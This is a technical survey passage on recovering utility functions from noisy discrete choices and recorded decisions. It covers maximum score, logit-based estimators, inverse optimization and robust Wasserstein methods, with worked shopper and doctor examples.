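Chiang and Rafi (2026), in *Maximum Score and Non-Smooth M-Estimators with Multiway Dependence*, cite Gary Chamberlain's 1986 result that, with independent observations, no well-behaved estimator reaches the n^(−1/2) rate under the median restriction alone. They find an exception for data in which many consumers each face the same products. Choices that share a consumer or a product depend on one another, and with n consumers and n products, the errors of both maximum score and probit then generally shrink like n^(−1/2). The rates match because the shared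 shocks slow probit more than they slow maximum score. If the n² choices were independent, the cube-root rate of maximum score would give a smaller error, of order n^(−2/3).

### Faster estimates from stronger assumptions

Joel Horowitz's 1992 smoothed maximum score estimator replaces the all-or-nothing count with a gradual one. An offer on which the candidate θ predicts a near tie counts partly for each side, and the analyst narrows the range treated as near ties as the data grow. Gao and Xu report that the error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/5) when the smoothing curve is the normal distribution function, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times the data. More elaborate curves bring the rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/2). The estimate also follows a normal distribution in large samples. The analyst must assume that the choice probability changes smoothly with the options, and must choose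 how wide the range of near ties is.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, reach the n^(−1/2) rate itself. They replace the count with a smooth score and choose the θ that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ φ(θ·zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) φ(−θ·zᵢ)],

where φ is an increasing function that flattens as it rises. One of their choices is φ(v) = −log(1 + exp(−v)). This turns the formula into the log-likelihood of an ordinary logit model. The theorem can therefore be read as a statement about when logit recovers the right relative weights even though the noise is not logit.

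It needs two conditions beyond the usual technical ones. The probability of choosing an option must depend on the pair only through the true utility difference. And among offers with the same true utility difference, the average of any other weighted sum of the features must be proportional to that difference. Under these conditions, among offers with the same true utility difference, the differences implied by any candidate weights vary around their average. This variation lowers the average score because φ flattens as it rises. Some multiple of the true θ gives the same average without this variation, so it scores at least as well. The best weights are therefore a multiple of the true ones.

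The condition on the features holds if their differences follow a multivariate normal distribution centred on zero, or another distribution with elliptical contours. An experimenter can arrange this by drawing the offers from such a distribution, but can't control the distribution in market data. The condition on probabilities is the more serious limitation, because it excludes the case that made the median restriction attractive, in which a shopper compares some pairs carefully and guesses on others with the same utility difference. In simulations where the noise varied between observations, Mukherjee and colleagues found that logistic regression did worse than a support vector machine, a classifier that Liu and colleagues' theorem does not cover.

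Liu and colleagues' simulations confirm the rate. With two weights and normally distributed features, increasing the sample from 250 to 1,000 reduced the typical error in the direction of the weights from 0.373 to 0.242 radians for maximum score, and from 0.202 to 0.101 for the logistic version. The simulated noise was itself logistic, so the comparison shows how much less accurate maximum score is when the logit model is correct. The simulations don't test how the logistic version performs when that model is wrong.

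An analyst who accepts that one unknown link function applies to all pairs can also estimate that function along with the utility, as Stephen Cosslett showed in 1983. For each candidate θ, the analyst sorts the offers by predicted utility difference and fits the increasing curve that makes the observed choices most likely. If three equally large groups of offers, in order, show choice shares of 55, 70 and 65 per cent, the best increasing fit is 55, 67.5 and 67.5 per cent. The estimate of θ is the candidate whose fitted curve gives the highest likelihood. In 1993 Roger Klein and Richard Spady replaced the step function with a smooth curve. Their estimate is normally distributed, converges at the n^(−1/2) rate and is as precise as the assumptions allow. Mukherjee and colleagues identify the extra assumption as the one above, that choice probabilities depend only on the utility difference.

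Estimating the curve has two advantages over the median restriction. The analyst can predict how often the agent will choose each option. And a constant lean towards the left-hand basket does no harm if the analyst records the positions, because the fitted curve need not pass through one half when the utilities are equal. (Developers who train language models on human comparisons face the same unknown curve.)

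### Noisy choices without a formula for utility

All these estimators assume a utility function with a fixed list of weights. *Recovering utility* shows that counting explained choices can also work for much larger classes. Its Theorem 3 concerns options described by d numbers, such as the quantities of d goods. The observer draws both options in each pair independently at random, in such a way that no region is left out. The noise must meet three requirements:

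- If the agent prefers x to y, it chooses x with a probability above one half.
- If the agent is indifferent, it chooses each option half the time.
- The probability of choosing the preferred option, over all pairs and all preferences in the class, stays above some fixed number that is itself greater than one half.

Apart from this, the error rate may vary almost arbitrarily from pair to pair. A utility function explains a choice if it ranks the chosen option at least as high as the rejected one. The estimate uₙ is any utility function in the class that explains the most choices.

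To fix the units, the theorem defines a basket's utility as the amount of each good in the balanced basket that the agent likes equally well. A shopper with θ = 0.6 is indifferent between four loaves with one bag and about 2.3 of each, so the first basket has a utility of about 2.3. The class must also satisfy one of two conditions. In the Lipschitz case, the same limit on how fast utility can change as the basket changes applies to every utility function in the class. In the homothetic case, scaling two baskets by the same factor never reverses the preference between them.

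Under these conditions, uₙ converges to the true utility function u*. Moreover, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between them is at most

C (K √(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D),

where D = d in the Lipschitz case and D = 2d in the homothetic case. C and K are constants that don't depend on the sample size. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of pairs that the class can explain whatever the answers, using a different utility function for each pattern if necessary. If there is no such largest number, the bound is empty.

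Both terms inside the brackets shrink like n^(−1/2), so the whole bound shrinks like n^(−1/(2D)), and halving it takes 4^D times as much data. In the Lipschitz case, that is 16 times as much with two goods, 64 times with three, and about a million times with ten. In the homothetic case, two goods require 256 times as much. These figures describe a guarantee for every class that meets the conditions, and a particular estimate may improve much faster.

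The third requirement on the noise excludes logit and probit models, along with any other link that passes smoothly through one half. Under these links, the chance of choosing the better option falls towards one half as the utility difference approaches zero. Since the observer draws baskets from a continuous range, some pairs are arbitrarily close to a tie, so no fixed number above one half lies below all the choice probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to an agent who presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time however much is at stake, but not to one who makes more mistakes when the options are nearly equal, as people do in random utility models.

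This requirement makes estimation easier, but it is also less realistic. Return to the evenly spread tipping points, but suppose the shopper errs on 30 per cent of offers regardless of how close they are. A value of θ that is off by δ then matches 0.4nδ fewer choices than the true value on average, instead of nδ² fewer. With 1,000 offers, this expected gap exceeds its standard deviation once δ is above about 0.005, compared with 0.1 before. Doubling the number of offers halves this threshold. The cube-root case was harder because the shopper decided close calls almost at random, which the theorem rules out.

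### Learning from decisions under uncertainty

So far the agent's errors have been random. Someone who consistently overlooks relevant information makes systematic errors, which a majority vote can't average out. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, by Laidlaw and Russell, shows that an observer can sometimes still recover such a person's preferences if the person decides without knowing the outcome.

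Their example is an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one, scaled to add up to one. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor starts treating at 20 per cent, then c = 0.2, and a missed heart attack counts four times as much as a needless treatment. The observer calculates each patient's probability from the records and looks for the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

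To estimate c within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

log(2/δ)/(p ε)

decisions, where p is the density of patients around the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then 185 decisions locate c within 0.02 with 95 per cent probability. If a perfect test told the doctor who was having a heart attack, every value of c would lead to the same decisions, and no amount of data would reveal it.

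Now suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure. A patient whose risk is 60 per cent given the full record, but only 10 per cent given blood pressure, goes untreated. An observer who assumed that the doctor used the full record would wrongly infer that c is above 0.6. An observer who knows what the doctor looks at can avoid this error by calculating the probabilities from blood pressure alone. The same number of decisions is then enough, where p is now the density of these new probabilities.

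If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor uses, they must infer that from the decisions too. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this is possible under a further condition. Roughly, as c changes, the doctor's rule must not abruptly become easier or harder to imitate with a different set of information. The number of decisions in their guarantee grows with 1/ε², so halving the error can take four times the data instead of twice. They also give an example where the condition fails and c cannot be recovered.

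This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor makes the best use of whatever information she considers. If the observer instead knew only that the doctor's expected cost was within some margin of the lowest possible, even unlimited decisions would not determine c. The results also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor applies her rule without random slips. After a single slip, there may be no threshold that fits every decision. An analyst could then look for the threshold that explains the most decisions, as maximum score does, but Laidlaw and Russell's sample sizes would no longer apply.

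### Eliciting utility over lotteries

An experimenter who can choose the questions can also learn from uncertainty by offering lotteries. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate the utility of money from such choices. They assume no formula for utility, but they do assume logit noise with an unknown spread σ.

The method estimates σ and the utility of every payoff in the questions. The analyst may require the utility function to be increasing, to have diminishing returns, and to have a limited slope. As before, the lowest payoff, $0, has a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. Chen and Liu first estimate the ratio of each utility to σ. With these ratios as the unknowns, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so standard software can maximise it. The ratio for the highest payoff is 1/σ,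 which gives σ, and multiplying the other ratios by σ gives the other utilities.

Suppose an agent's utilities for the earlier payoffs of $0, $50 and $100 are 0, 0.7 and 1, and its σ is 0.1. Offered $50 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $100, the agent takes the $50 about 73 per cent of the time, because the log-odds are (0.7 − 0.6)/0.1 = 1. An agent with a utility of 0.8 for $50 and a σ of 0.2 would take the $50 equally often. We need a second question to tell the two agents apart, as we did to separate the shopper's θ and σ. If the chance of $100 rises to 80 per cent, the first agent takes the $50 27 per cent of the time and the second takes it 50 per cent of the time.

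The general condition for a unique estimate is similar. Each question has a list of differences between its two lotteries' probabilities, one for each payoff other than $0. With N payoffs including $0, there must be N − 1 lists, none of which is a linear combination of the others. A useful new question therefore has a list that differs as much as possible from the earlier ones. The estimate can also fail at either extreme of σ. If some permitted utility function explains every answer, maximizing the likelihood drives σ towards zero, so Chen and Liu impose a lower limit on it. If no permitted function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the estimated σ is infinite, and the fitted model gives each option a probability of one half.

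For K questions and N tested payoffs, Chen and Liu give a bound of order √(N/K) on the error at the tested payoffs, and estimating the payoffs in between adds an error of order 1/N. With a fixed set of payoffs, four times as many questions halve the bound at those payoffs. The formula understates the error when the number of payoffs grows, because it assumes that the information about the least-tested combination of payoffs stays constant. The squared probability differences in any one question add up to at most 2, and this total is spread over N − 1 unknowns. The least-tested combination therefore gets at most 2/(N − 1), which makes the bound at best of order N/√K. Doubling the number of payoffs then requires four times as many questions to keep the bound the same. Chen and Liu propose a questionnaire in which the number of questions grows like the square of the number of payoffs, so their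 bound would not shrink under this correction. An experimenter with a few hundred answers would do better to test a handful of payoffs in varied combinations.

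## Estimating from recorded quantities

A recorded quantity is more informative than an either-or choice, because the analyst can measure how far it lies from the quantity that a candidate utility function predicts. As in ordinary regression, the natural approach is to choose the θ that minimises the prediction loss, here the average squared distance between recorded and predicted decisions. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that this method finds the right θ even if the analyst doesn't know the shape of the noise, provided the noise averages zero.

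### What the noise must satisfy

Let t stand for what the observer knows about the situation, such as the prices, the budget or the weather. An agent with parameter θ makes the decision x(t; θ), and the record shows

y = x(t; θ) + w,

where w is the noise. Aswani and colleagues impose three conditions:

- The noise has a mean of zero and a finite variance, and it is independent of the situation and of the agent's decision.
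- For every other parameter value θ′, agents with θ and θ′ would decide differently in some situations, and those situations occur with positive probability.
- For each candidate value, the best decision is unique in almost every situation.

The noise may be normal, skewed or limited to two values. A mean of zero is enough here because each record contains the full size of its error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. With either-or choices, a mean of zero was almost useless because the noise could still favour the worse basket most of the time. The first condition excludes the shopper who over-reports bread by 0.1 on average.

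Constraints can violate the second condition. Suppose a shop sells each customer at most eight loaves. At $3 a loaf and a budget of $50, a shopper with θ = 0.6 wants ten loaves and one with θ = 0.7 wants almost twelve, but both buy eight, as does everyone else with θ above 0.48. If the price sometimes rises to $5, the two shoppers buy six and seven loaves at that price, and the observer can tell them apart.

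To see why the method works, consider the expected loss of a candidate θ′:

E[(y − x(t; θ′))²] = E[(x(t; θ) − x(t; θ′))²] + E[w²].

Expanding the square also produces a term that multiplies the noise by the difference between the two decisions, but it averages zero. The variance of the noise, E[w²], is the same for every candidate. The remaining term is zero at the true θ and positive everywhere else, so with unlimited data the true θ has the lowest loss. This argument requires the noise to average zero in every situation, but the spread of the noise can vary between situations. Aswani and colleagues make the stronger assumption of full independence. Their full proof also requires that the decisions and parameters be bounded and that the agent's problem be convex, which rules out separate local optima.

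### Why the search is hard

Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising the prediction loss is NP-hard, even when the agent's own task is trivial. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their proof, the agent in situation (i, j, k) picks the number closest to aᵢ × bⱼ × cₖ, so its decision is that product. The observer has a three-way table of recorded numbers and must jointly find the values of a, b and c whose products fit it best. This fitting problem was already known to be NP-hard.

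In some cases, the best estimate of θ is an average. It is the average of y − t if the decision is x = θ + t, and the average of the recorded spending shares for a shopper with logarithmic utility. When there are only a few parameters, the analyst can calculate the loss at each point on a grid of their possible values. Each calculation is a convex problem because θ is fixed. With 100 values for each parameter, three parameters require a million calculations and five require ten billion. Aswani and colleagues recommend the grid for at most four or five parameters. They also let the predicted decision fall short of the optimum by a small margin ε, which makes the loss change smoothly. Otherwise, predictions may jump as θ changes, and the grid could miss the best value.

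### Why the easier methods converge to the wrong answer

Two earlier methods, one by Arezou Keshavarz and colleagues (2011) and one by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues (2015), avoid this search. They measure how badly the recorded decision violates the optimality conditions, rather than predicting the agent's decision, and choose the θ that minimizes the violations. If the objective is linear in θ, this is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The methods work when the records are exact, because the true θ then produces no violations. Noise in the records can make the true θ produce violations too, and another value may produce smaller ones.

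Suppose the shopper has θ = 0.6 and a budget of $50, but the record shows $45 spent on bread half the time and $15 the other half, with the rest spent on coffee. The average spent on bread is the correct $30, so minimising the prediction loss gives θ = 0.6. The suboptimality loss instead measures how much less utility the recorded basket provides than the best one. At θ = 0.6, this loss is 0.311 for the $45 record and 0.192 for the $15 record, although both are $15 off. The $45 record has the larger loss because it leaves only $5 for coffee, and logarithmic utility falls steeply when a quantity is small. Raising θ reduces the weight on coffee, so the average suboptimality loss is lowest at about θ = 0.66, and more records will not correct this error.

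Much like Halevy and colleagues, Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, picks the candidate utility function under which the shopper wasted the least money. For the same two records, the average waste is lowest at about θ = 0.69. In simulations with noisy consumption, the method predicted demand better than standard machine-learning methods, though a method can predict demand well without finding the right θ.

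Aswani and colleagues' first experiment has an even larger bias. An agent chooses a number x between −1 and 1 to minimise the cost (θ + t)x, where t is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The true θ is 1, so θ + t is never negative and the agent always chooses −1. Each choice is recorded with standard normal noise. A candidate θ′ below 1 wrongly predicts a choice of +1 whenever t is below −θ′, a fraction (1 − θ′)/2 of the time. Each wrong prediction adds 4 to the expected squared error. The expected prediction loss is therefore 1 + 2(1 − θ′), which is lowest at θ′ = 1.

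The method of Bertsimas and colleagues calculates how much more the recorded decision costs than the best allowed decision. It squares this excess cost, counting negative values as zero, since a noisy record can lie outside the allowed range and look better than any allowed decision. Write g = θ′ + t:

- If g is positive, the candidate correctly predicts −1, and the excess cost is g × w. It is negative half the time, so the average squared penalty is g²/2.
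- If g is negative, the candidate wrongly predicts +1, and the excess cost is |g| × (2 − w). The average squared penalty is about 4.99g².

Averaging over all values of t gives an expected loss of

(1 + θ′)³/12 + 4.99(1 − θ′)³/6.

This is lowest where (1 + θ′)/(1 − θ′) equals the square root of 9.99, or about 3.16, which gives θ′ ≈ 0.52. The loss there is 0.385, well below the 0.667 at the true value. The penalty for noise grows with g, the amount at stake in the decision, so a candidate that implies a smaller g gets a lower loss even though it sometimes predicts the wrong choice.

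The simulations agree with this calculation. With 1,000 records, the average error of the Bertsimas method was 0.478, close to the theoretical limit of 0.481. For the method of Keshavarz and colleagues, a similar calculation gives a limit of 0.819, and the simulated error was 0.817. Minimising the prediction loss gave an error of 0.0009. The setup favoured this last method, because the true θ was the highest value the analyst allowed, so the estimate could not be too high. But when Aswani and colleagues drew the true θ at random, the method's estimates still followed the true values, while the other two methods' estimates did not.

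Squaring causes the bias in this experiment. If the analyst averaged the signed excess costs instead, positive and negative noise would cancel because the cost is linear in x, and the average would be lowest at θ′ = 1. This would not help with the shopper's logarithmic utility, where the bias arises without any squaring.

The bias is not always large. In a second experiment, the agent chose x between 0 and 1 to minimise x² − (θ + t)x, so its best choice was often inside the range instead of at an end. With 1,000 records, the errors were 0.006 for the prediction loss, 0.024 for the Keshavarz method and 0.296 for the Bertsimas method.

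Aswani and colleagues also tried all three methods on thermostat settings from a building in Berkeley. Their model had two unknowns: how much the occupants cared about saving energy, and how much warmer than the outside air they wanted the room to be. With 1,000 records for fitting and 14,500 for testing, the mean squared error was 1.31 squared degrees Fahrenheit for the prediction loss and about 2.2 for both of the others. The comparison favours the prediction loss, which minimises the same quantity used for scoring. The occupants' true parameters are unknown, so the result is evidence only of better predictions. In theory, minimising the prediction loss converges to the best predictions the utility family allows, even if that family is wrong, provided the agent's problem always has a unique solution.

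### Smoothing first, fitting second

When there are too many parameters for a grid, Aswani and colleagues propose to remove the noise before looking for θ:

1. For each record, take a weighted average of all the records from similar situations, with more weight on the most similar ones. This estimates the decision without its noise.
2. Choose the θ for which these averages give up the least utility.

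For the shopper, the first step turns the records of $45 and $15 into $30. The suboptimality loss for $30 is zero at θ = 0.6, so this loss, which was biased on the raw records, now gives the right answer. The second step is a convex problem if the objective is linear in θ and the constraints don't depend on θ. The procedure also requires the best decision to be unique and to change smoothly enough with the situation that neighbouring records are informative.

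The analyst must choose how similar two situations need to be to be averaged together. A narrow window leaves too much noise in the averages, while a wide one mixes decisions that really were different. The problem gets worse as more variables describe the situation, because fewer records are close in all of them. Aswani and colleagues prove that with m such variables and n records, the largest smoothing error eventually falls below n^(−1/(18m)). Even with one variable, halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as much data. They don't establish the actual rate, but their simulations suggest it is much faster.

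In one of those simulations, which resembles the shopper's problem, an agent divides a fixed amount between two uses. Its utility is a weighted sum of logarithms with one unknown weight. The true weight was 1, and the analyst allowed values from 0.5 to 2. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole amount. With 1,000 records, the two-step method had an average error of 0.025. The other two methods both had an average error of 0.500, which suggests their estimates were at the lower limit of 0.5 every time.

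### Many records of one decision

Smoothing is simplest when the situation never changes, because every record then measures the same decision. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) studies this case, using examples such as a patient who writes down what they eat each day. The method picks the decision closest to the average of the K records from among those that would be optimal for some permitted utility function.

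A short argument limits the error. Let z be the true decision, ȳ the average record and ẑ the estimate. The true decision is one of the candidates, and ẑ is the candidate closest to ȳ, so ẑ is no further from ȳ than z is. The distance from ẑ to z is therefore at most twice the distance from ȳ to z. If σ² is the expected squared size of the noise in one record, the expected distance from ȳ to z is at most σ/√K, and the expected error is at most 2σ/√K. To bring it down to ε, the analyst needs no more than

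K = 4σ²/ε²

records. If σ is $10, 400 records are enough for an expected error of $1. In Ahmadi and colleagues' simulations, the average error was only 30 to 39 per cent of the bound.

Fitting a single decision to all the records is important because earlier methods, which allow a separate optimal decision for each record, can select a utility function that is constant along a whole edge of the feasible set. Each record then gets its own point on that edge. In simulations with ten variables, Ahmadi and colleagues averaged these separate points and found a total error of 3.6 to 3.8, however many records they used. The error of the single fitted decision fell from 1.5 with ten records to 0.06 with 10,000. With 50 variables and 10,000 records, calculating the single decision took about 8 milliseconds, whereas the standard method reached its ten-minute limit with only 100 records.

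Repeated records at the same prices can reveal the shopper's decision, but they may not identify the utility function. Suppose a shopper has the linear utility θb + (1 − θ)c, where b and c are the quantities of bread and coffee, and bread costs $3 and coffee $2. The shopper spends everything on bread if θ is above 0.6 and everything on coffee if it is below. A million records at these prices could show that the shopper buys only bread, but θ could still be anything from 0.6 to 1. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore report the set of all utility functions for which the estimated decision is optimal. The observer needs records at other prices to narrow this set.

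### How uncertain is the estimate?

Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, estimate a probability distribution over θ instead of a single best value, to show which other values are plausible. The analyst starts with a prior distribution and specifies a family for the noise, such as a normal distribution with unknown spread. A computer then proposes a value of θ, finds the agent's best decision in every recorded situation and calculates how probable the records would be if that value were correct. It accepts or rejects the value accordingly and repeats the process thousands of times. The accepted values approximate the distribution over θ.

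The second version covers changing tastes. The agent's θ varies around a central value, as with the shopper whose guests drink coffee, and each record shows exactly what the agent chose. The prediction loss can fail here because the average of the best decisions under varying tastes is generally not the best decision under average tastes, though the two coincide with logarithmic utility and spending shares. The records may help the analyst decide between the two versions. With a linear objective, an exact choice lies on the boundary of the feasible set, so records in the interior or outside the set can't come from changing tastes alone.

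As the number of records grows, the distribution concentrates around the true θ, provided that the situations vary enough and the assumed noise model is right. Chan and colleagues tested regions that should contain the true θ 95 per cent of the time. Over 100 repetitions of each simulation, the regions contained it 93 to 99 per cent of the time. For a linear problem with 20 unknown weights and low noise, the typical spread of the plausible directions of θ fell from 43 degrees with 50 records to 3.3 degrees with 1,000. Computing the result for 1,000 records took more than 22 hours, because every proposal requires solving 1,000 optimisation problems.

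These simulations used the same noise family to generate and analyse the records, so the good coverage shows that the method works when the analyst has chosen the right family. Minimising the prediction loss does not require choosing a noise family, but it does not by itself produce a measure of uncertainty.

### When both the agent and the record are inexact

An agent may accept any decision within some margin of the best one, and the recorded decision may also contain noise. Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, shows that methods based on optimality violations fail to separate this margin from the noise. In one example, the agent minimises x² between −1 and 1 and accepts any cost within 1 of the lowest, so every allowed number is acceptable. If the agent picks among them uniformly at random and the noise is uniform between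 −3 and 3, the Bertsimas method estimates the margin at about 9.8, compared with 1.7 without noise. As the noise increases, the estimate grows without limit, although the agent's actual margin stays at 1.

Aswani proposes a consistent estimator of both θ and the margin, but the analyst must know the range of the noise. Roughly, the estimated margin is the smallest one that would explain all the records. Suppose a survey's errors never exceed $2 in either direction, and the recorded spending on bread at fixed prices ranges from $24 to $36. If there are enough data to show the full range, the shopper's actual spending must range from $26 to $34. The method requires the noise and the decisions to reach every part of their ranges eventually. A single record with an error larger than the analyst thought possible can inflate the margin, and the next section covers methods that protect against such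 outliers.

### Errors at corners

The assumption that noise averages zero often fails when the agent's best decision is at a corner of the feasible set. Suppose the shopper with linear utility has a θ of 0.8, so the best choice is to spend all $50 on bread. If every record stays within the budget, recorded spending on bread cannot exceed $50. Any error must lower the recorded amount, so the errors cannot average zero.

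Ahmadi and colleagues prove this for any linear problem with a unique best decision. Every other feasible decision gives the agent less utility. If feasible records averaged out to the best decision, their average utility would equal the highest possible utility, which can happen only if every record is exact.

Suppose that the records average $46 on bread and $4 on coffee. At θ = 0.6, the shopper would be indifferent between all ways of spending the $50, so this value fits every record perfectly. The prediction loss therefore selects 0.6, and the analyst concludes that a shopper with a strong preference for bread has no preference. Ahmadi and colleagues have a second step that moves the estimate to a nearby corner if the fit does not get much worse. In simulations with ten variables and noise that averaged zero, this step found the exact corner in 75 per cent of cases with ten records and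 in all cases with 1,000 or more. But it can't correct a biased average, and additional records that average $46 would make the evidence against the corner appear stronger.

Varying prices can reduce the damage. No single θ makes the shopper indifferent at every price, and $46 is closer to $50 than to zero, so the prediction loss will usually still be lower for a θ that predicts buying only bread. But with curved utility, the predicted decision may approach the corner gradually, so a θ that predicts slightly less than the maximum can fit the records better than the true θ.

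Measurement noise can avoid the problem because, unlike decision errors, it can produce records of choices the agent could not have made. In Aswani and colleagues' first experiment, about half the records were below −1, the lowest number the agent could choose. Aswani and colleagues mention bounded rationality as one source of noise, but at a corner it conflicts with their assumption that the noise has zero mean. If many records lie at a limit and none lie beyond it, the errors may be pushing choices inward.

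### Errors in prices

All these methods treat the situation t as known exactly. Errors in the recorded prices can bias the estimate, even when the price errors and quantity errors each average zero.

Suppose a shopper with θ = 0.6 and a budget of $50 buys ten loaves at $3 each. The record shows ten loaves, but half the time it gives the price as $2 and half the time as $4. Let q be the number of loaves the whole budget would buy at the recorded price, which is 25 or 12.5. A candidate θ′ predicts θ′q loaves, and the prediction loss is lowest at

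θ̂ = Σ qᵢbᵢ / Σ qᵢ² = (25 × 10 + 12.5 × 10) / (25² + 12.5²) = 0.48.

Taken separately, the records at $2 imply θ = 0.4 and those at $4 imply 0.8. Least squares gives the $2 records four times as much weight, because a change in θ′ has twice as much effect on the predicted number of loaves at $2 as at $4. Adding zero-mean noise to the quantities does not change the limit of 0.48 if the noise is independent of the recorded prices.

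In this family, the analyst can solve the problem by comparing spending instead of quantities. Ten loaves at the recorded prices cost $20 or $40, which is 40 or 80 per cent of the budget. These shares average to the correct 60 per cent. This depends on the logarithmic utility function and on price errors that average zero. If the shopper used coupons that the record omits, she always paid less than the recorded price, and the average share would be wrong.

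The bias changes direction if the record is right and the shopper misreads the price. The shopper buys 15 loaves if they think bread costs $2 and 7.5 if they think it costs $4. At the true price of $3, the average of 11.25 loaves takes up 67.5 per cent of the budget, so the analyst estimates θ at 0.675. Comparing spending doesn't help this time, since the shopper did spend that much on average. To correct the estimate, the analyst would need to know how shoppers misread prices.

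Even accurate prices can bias the estimate if they respond to tastes, a problem that economists call price endogeneity and that Grześkiewicz discusses. Suppose demand for bread is high in half the weeks, when shoppers spend 70 per cent of their $50 on it and sellers raise the price to $5. In the other weeks the share is 50 per cent and the price is $2.50. Shoppers buy seven loaves in the expensive weeks and ten in the cheap ones, and least squares on the quantities gives θ = 0.54 instead of the average of 0.6. The deviations from average tastes depend on the price, which violates the independence condition. Grześkiewicz's method holds preferences fixed and treats departures from the predicted purchases as demand shocks, but this does not make the shocks independent of the prices used to fit the prediction.

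## Protecting the estimate against the worst plausible noise

Least squares on recorded quantities finds the right θ only if the errors average zero. An analyst who can't justify that assumption can decide which errors are plausible and look for an estimate that does acceptably well under all of them.

### A few wild records

Suppose ten receipts record the share of a shopper's budget spent on bread. Nine show 0.4, and the tenth shows 4.0 because someone misplaced a decimal point. The mean is 0.76 and the median is 0.4. An analyst would notice this error, because a share can't exceed 1. If the tenth record were 0.9 instead, it would go unnoticed and still raise the mean to 0.45.

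In what statisticians call contamination, a fraction η of the records can contain anything, while the rest follow an ordinary noise law. A single bad record can move the mean any distance, but bad records can move the median only a limited distance as long as η is below one half. For example, if the ordinary noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, one record in ten is bad, and all the bad records are too high, the median settles at the value that five ninths of the good records fall below, which is 0.014 above θ. This is the largest shift the bad records can cause, but collecting more data won't remove it.

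The median provides this protection but is less precise than the mean when the noise is purely normal, needing about 57 per cent more records for the same accuracy. It also requires the ordinary noise to have a median of zero, instead of a mean of zero. For other families of utility functions, the analyst can get similar protection against wild recorded decisions by minimising the average absolute distance between recorded and predicted decisions, instead of the average squared distance.

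### A ball around the data

Contamination leaves most records intact. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues allow for errors in every record by using the Wasserstein distance. If we think of two probability distributions as piles of sand, this is the average distance we must move the sand to turn one pile into the other. Changing the 4.0 back to 0.4 moves a tenth of the sand by 3.6, so the distance is 0.36. Shifting all ten records by 0.36 in the same direction gives the same distance.

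The analyst chooses a radius ε and considers every distribution Q of situations and decisions within ε of the recorded data, provided that Q contains only decisions the agent could have made. These distributions form a ball around the data. The estimate is the θ with the smallest worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the maximum over Q in the ball of E_Q[loss(θ)].

The loss here is the suboptimality loss, because minimising the prediction loss is NP-hard even without a ball. If the objective is linear and its weights don't depend on the situation, the problem reduces to one convex program, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions. For quadratic objectives, finding the worst-case loss is NP-hard even for a single θ. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound, which in their experiments often equalled the worst-case loss when the radius was not too large.

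The shopper from the earlier example again has linear utility θb + (1 − θ)c and $50 to spend, but now θ = 0.65. On half the occasions bread costs $3 and coffee $2, so the best choice is to buy only bread. On the other half bread costs $4 and coffee $1, so it is best to buy only coffee. Every record shows $46 spent on the right good and $4 on the wrong one. Any θ between 0.6 and 0.8 makes the same purchases optimal at both sets of prices.

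For θ in this range, a misplaced dollar lowers utility by (5θ − 3)/6 when bread costs $3 and by (4 − 5θ)/4 when it costs $4. The average suboptimality loss is therefore (6 − 5θ)/6, which is lowest at θ = 0.8, the upper end of the range. A shopper with θ = 0.8 is indifferent between bread and coffee when bread costs $4, so this estimate does not predict which of the two the shopper will buy at those prices.

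Now allow the purchases, but not the prices, to differ from the records by an average of ε dollars. In the worst case, all the additional misplaced dollars fall where they do the most harm, so the loss becomes

(6 − 5θ)/6 + ε max{(5θ − 3)/6, (4 − 5θ)/4}.

Once ε exceeds $1, this is lowest at θ = 0.72, where a misplaced dollar does equal harm at both sets of prices. The protected estimate correctly predicts spending only on bread at one set of prices and only on coffee at the other. It is still not 0.65, and more records of the same kind would not bring it closer.

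### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the analyst knows that the noise moves the distribution of records by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε₀. If the radius is at least ε₀ plus an allowance for sampling error, the ball contains the noise-free distribution with probability 1 − β, where the analyst chooses β. When it does, the average suboptimality of the agent's future noise-free choices, measured by the estimated utility, is at most the calculated worst-case loss.

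The noise doesn't have to average zero or be independent of the prices. If a survey's errors never exceed $2, then ε₀ can be $2 even if every household errs in the same direction. The guarantee is therefore much more general than a consistency theorem for least squares, but it is also weaker, because the analyst has to know ε₀ and ε₀ does not shrink as the data grow.

The allowance for sampling error shrinks slowly as records are added. With k > 2 variables describing the situation and the decision, it is proportional to N^(−1/k) for N records. Halving it takes 16 times as much data with two prices and two quantities, and about 10³⁰ times as much with 50 of each. The theorem also requires extreme records to be very rare, so it may not cover heavy contamination.

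A low suboptimality loss implies accurate predictions only if utility is sufficiently curved. If γ is the minimum curvature of the utility function, the squared prediction error is at most 2/γ times the suboptimality loss. For the shopper with logarithmic utility and θ = 0.6, γ is about 3.9 when we measure the decision as bread's share of spending. An average loss of 0.005 then means the typical prediction error is at most about five percentage points. With linear utility, γ is zero, so the inequality puts no limit on the error.

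### Results with noisy decisions

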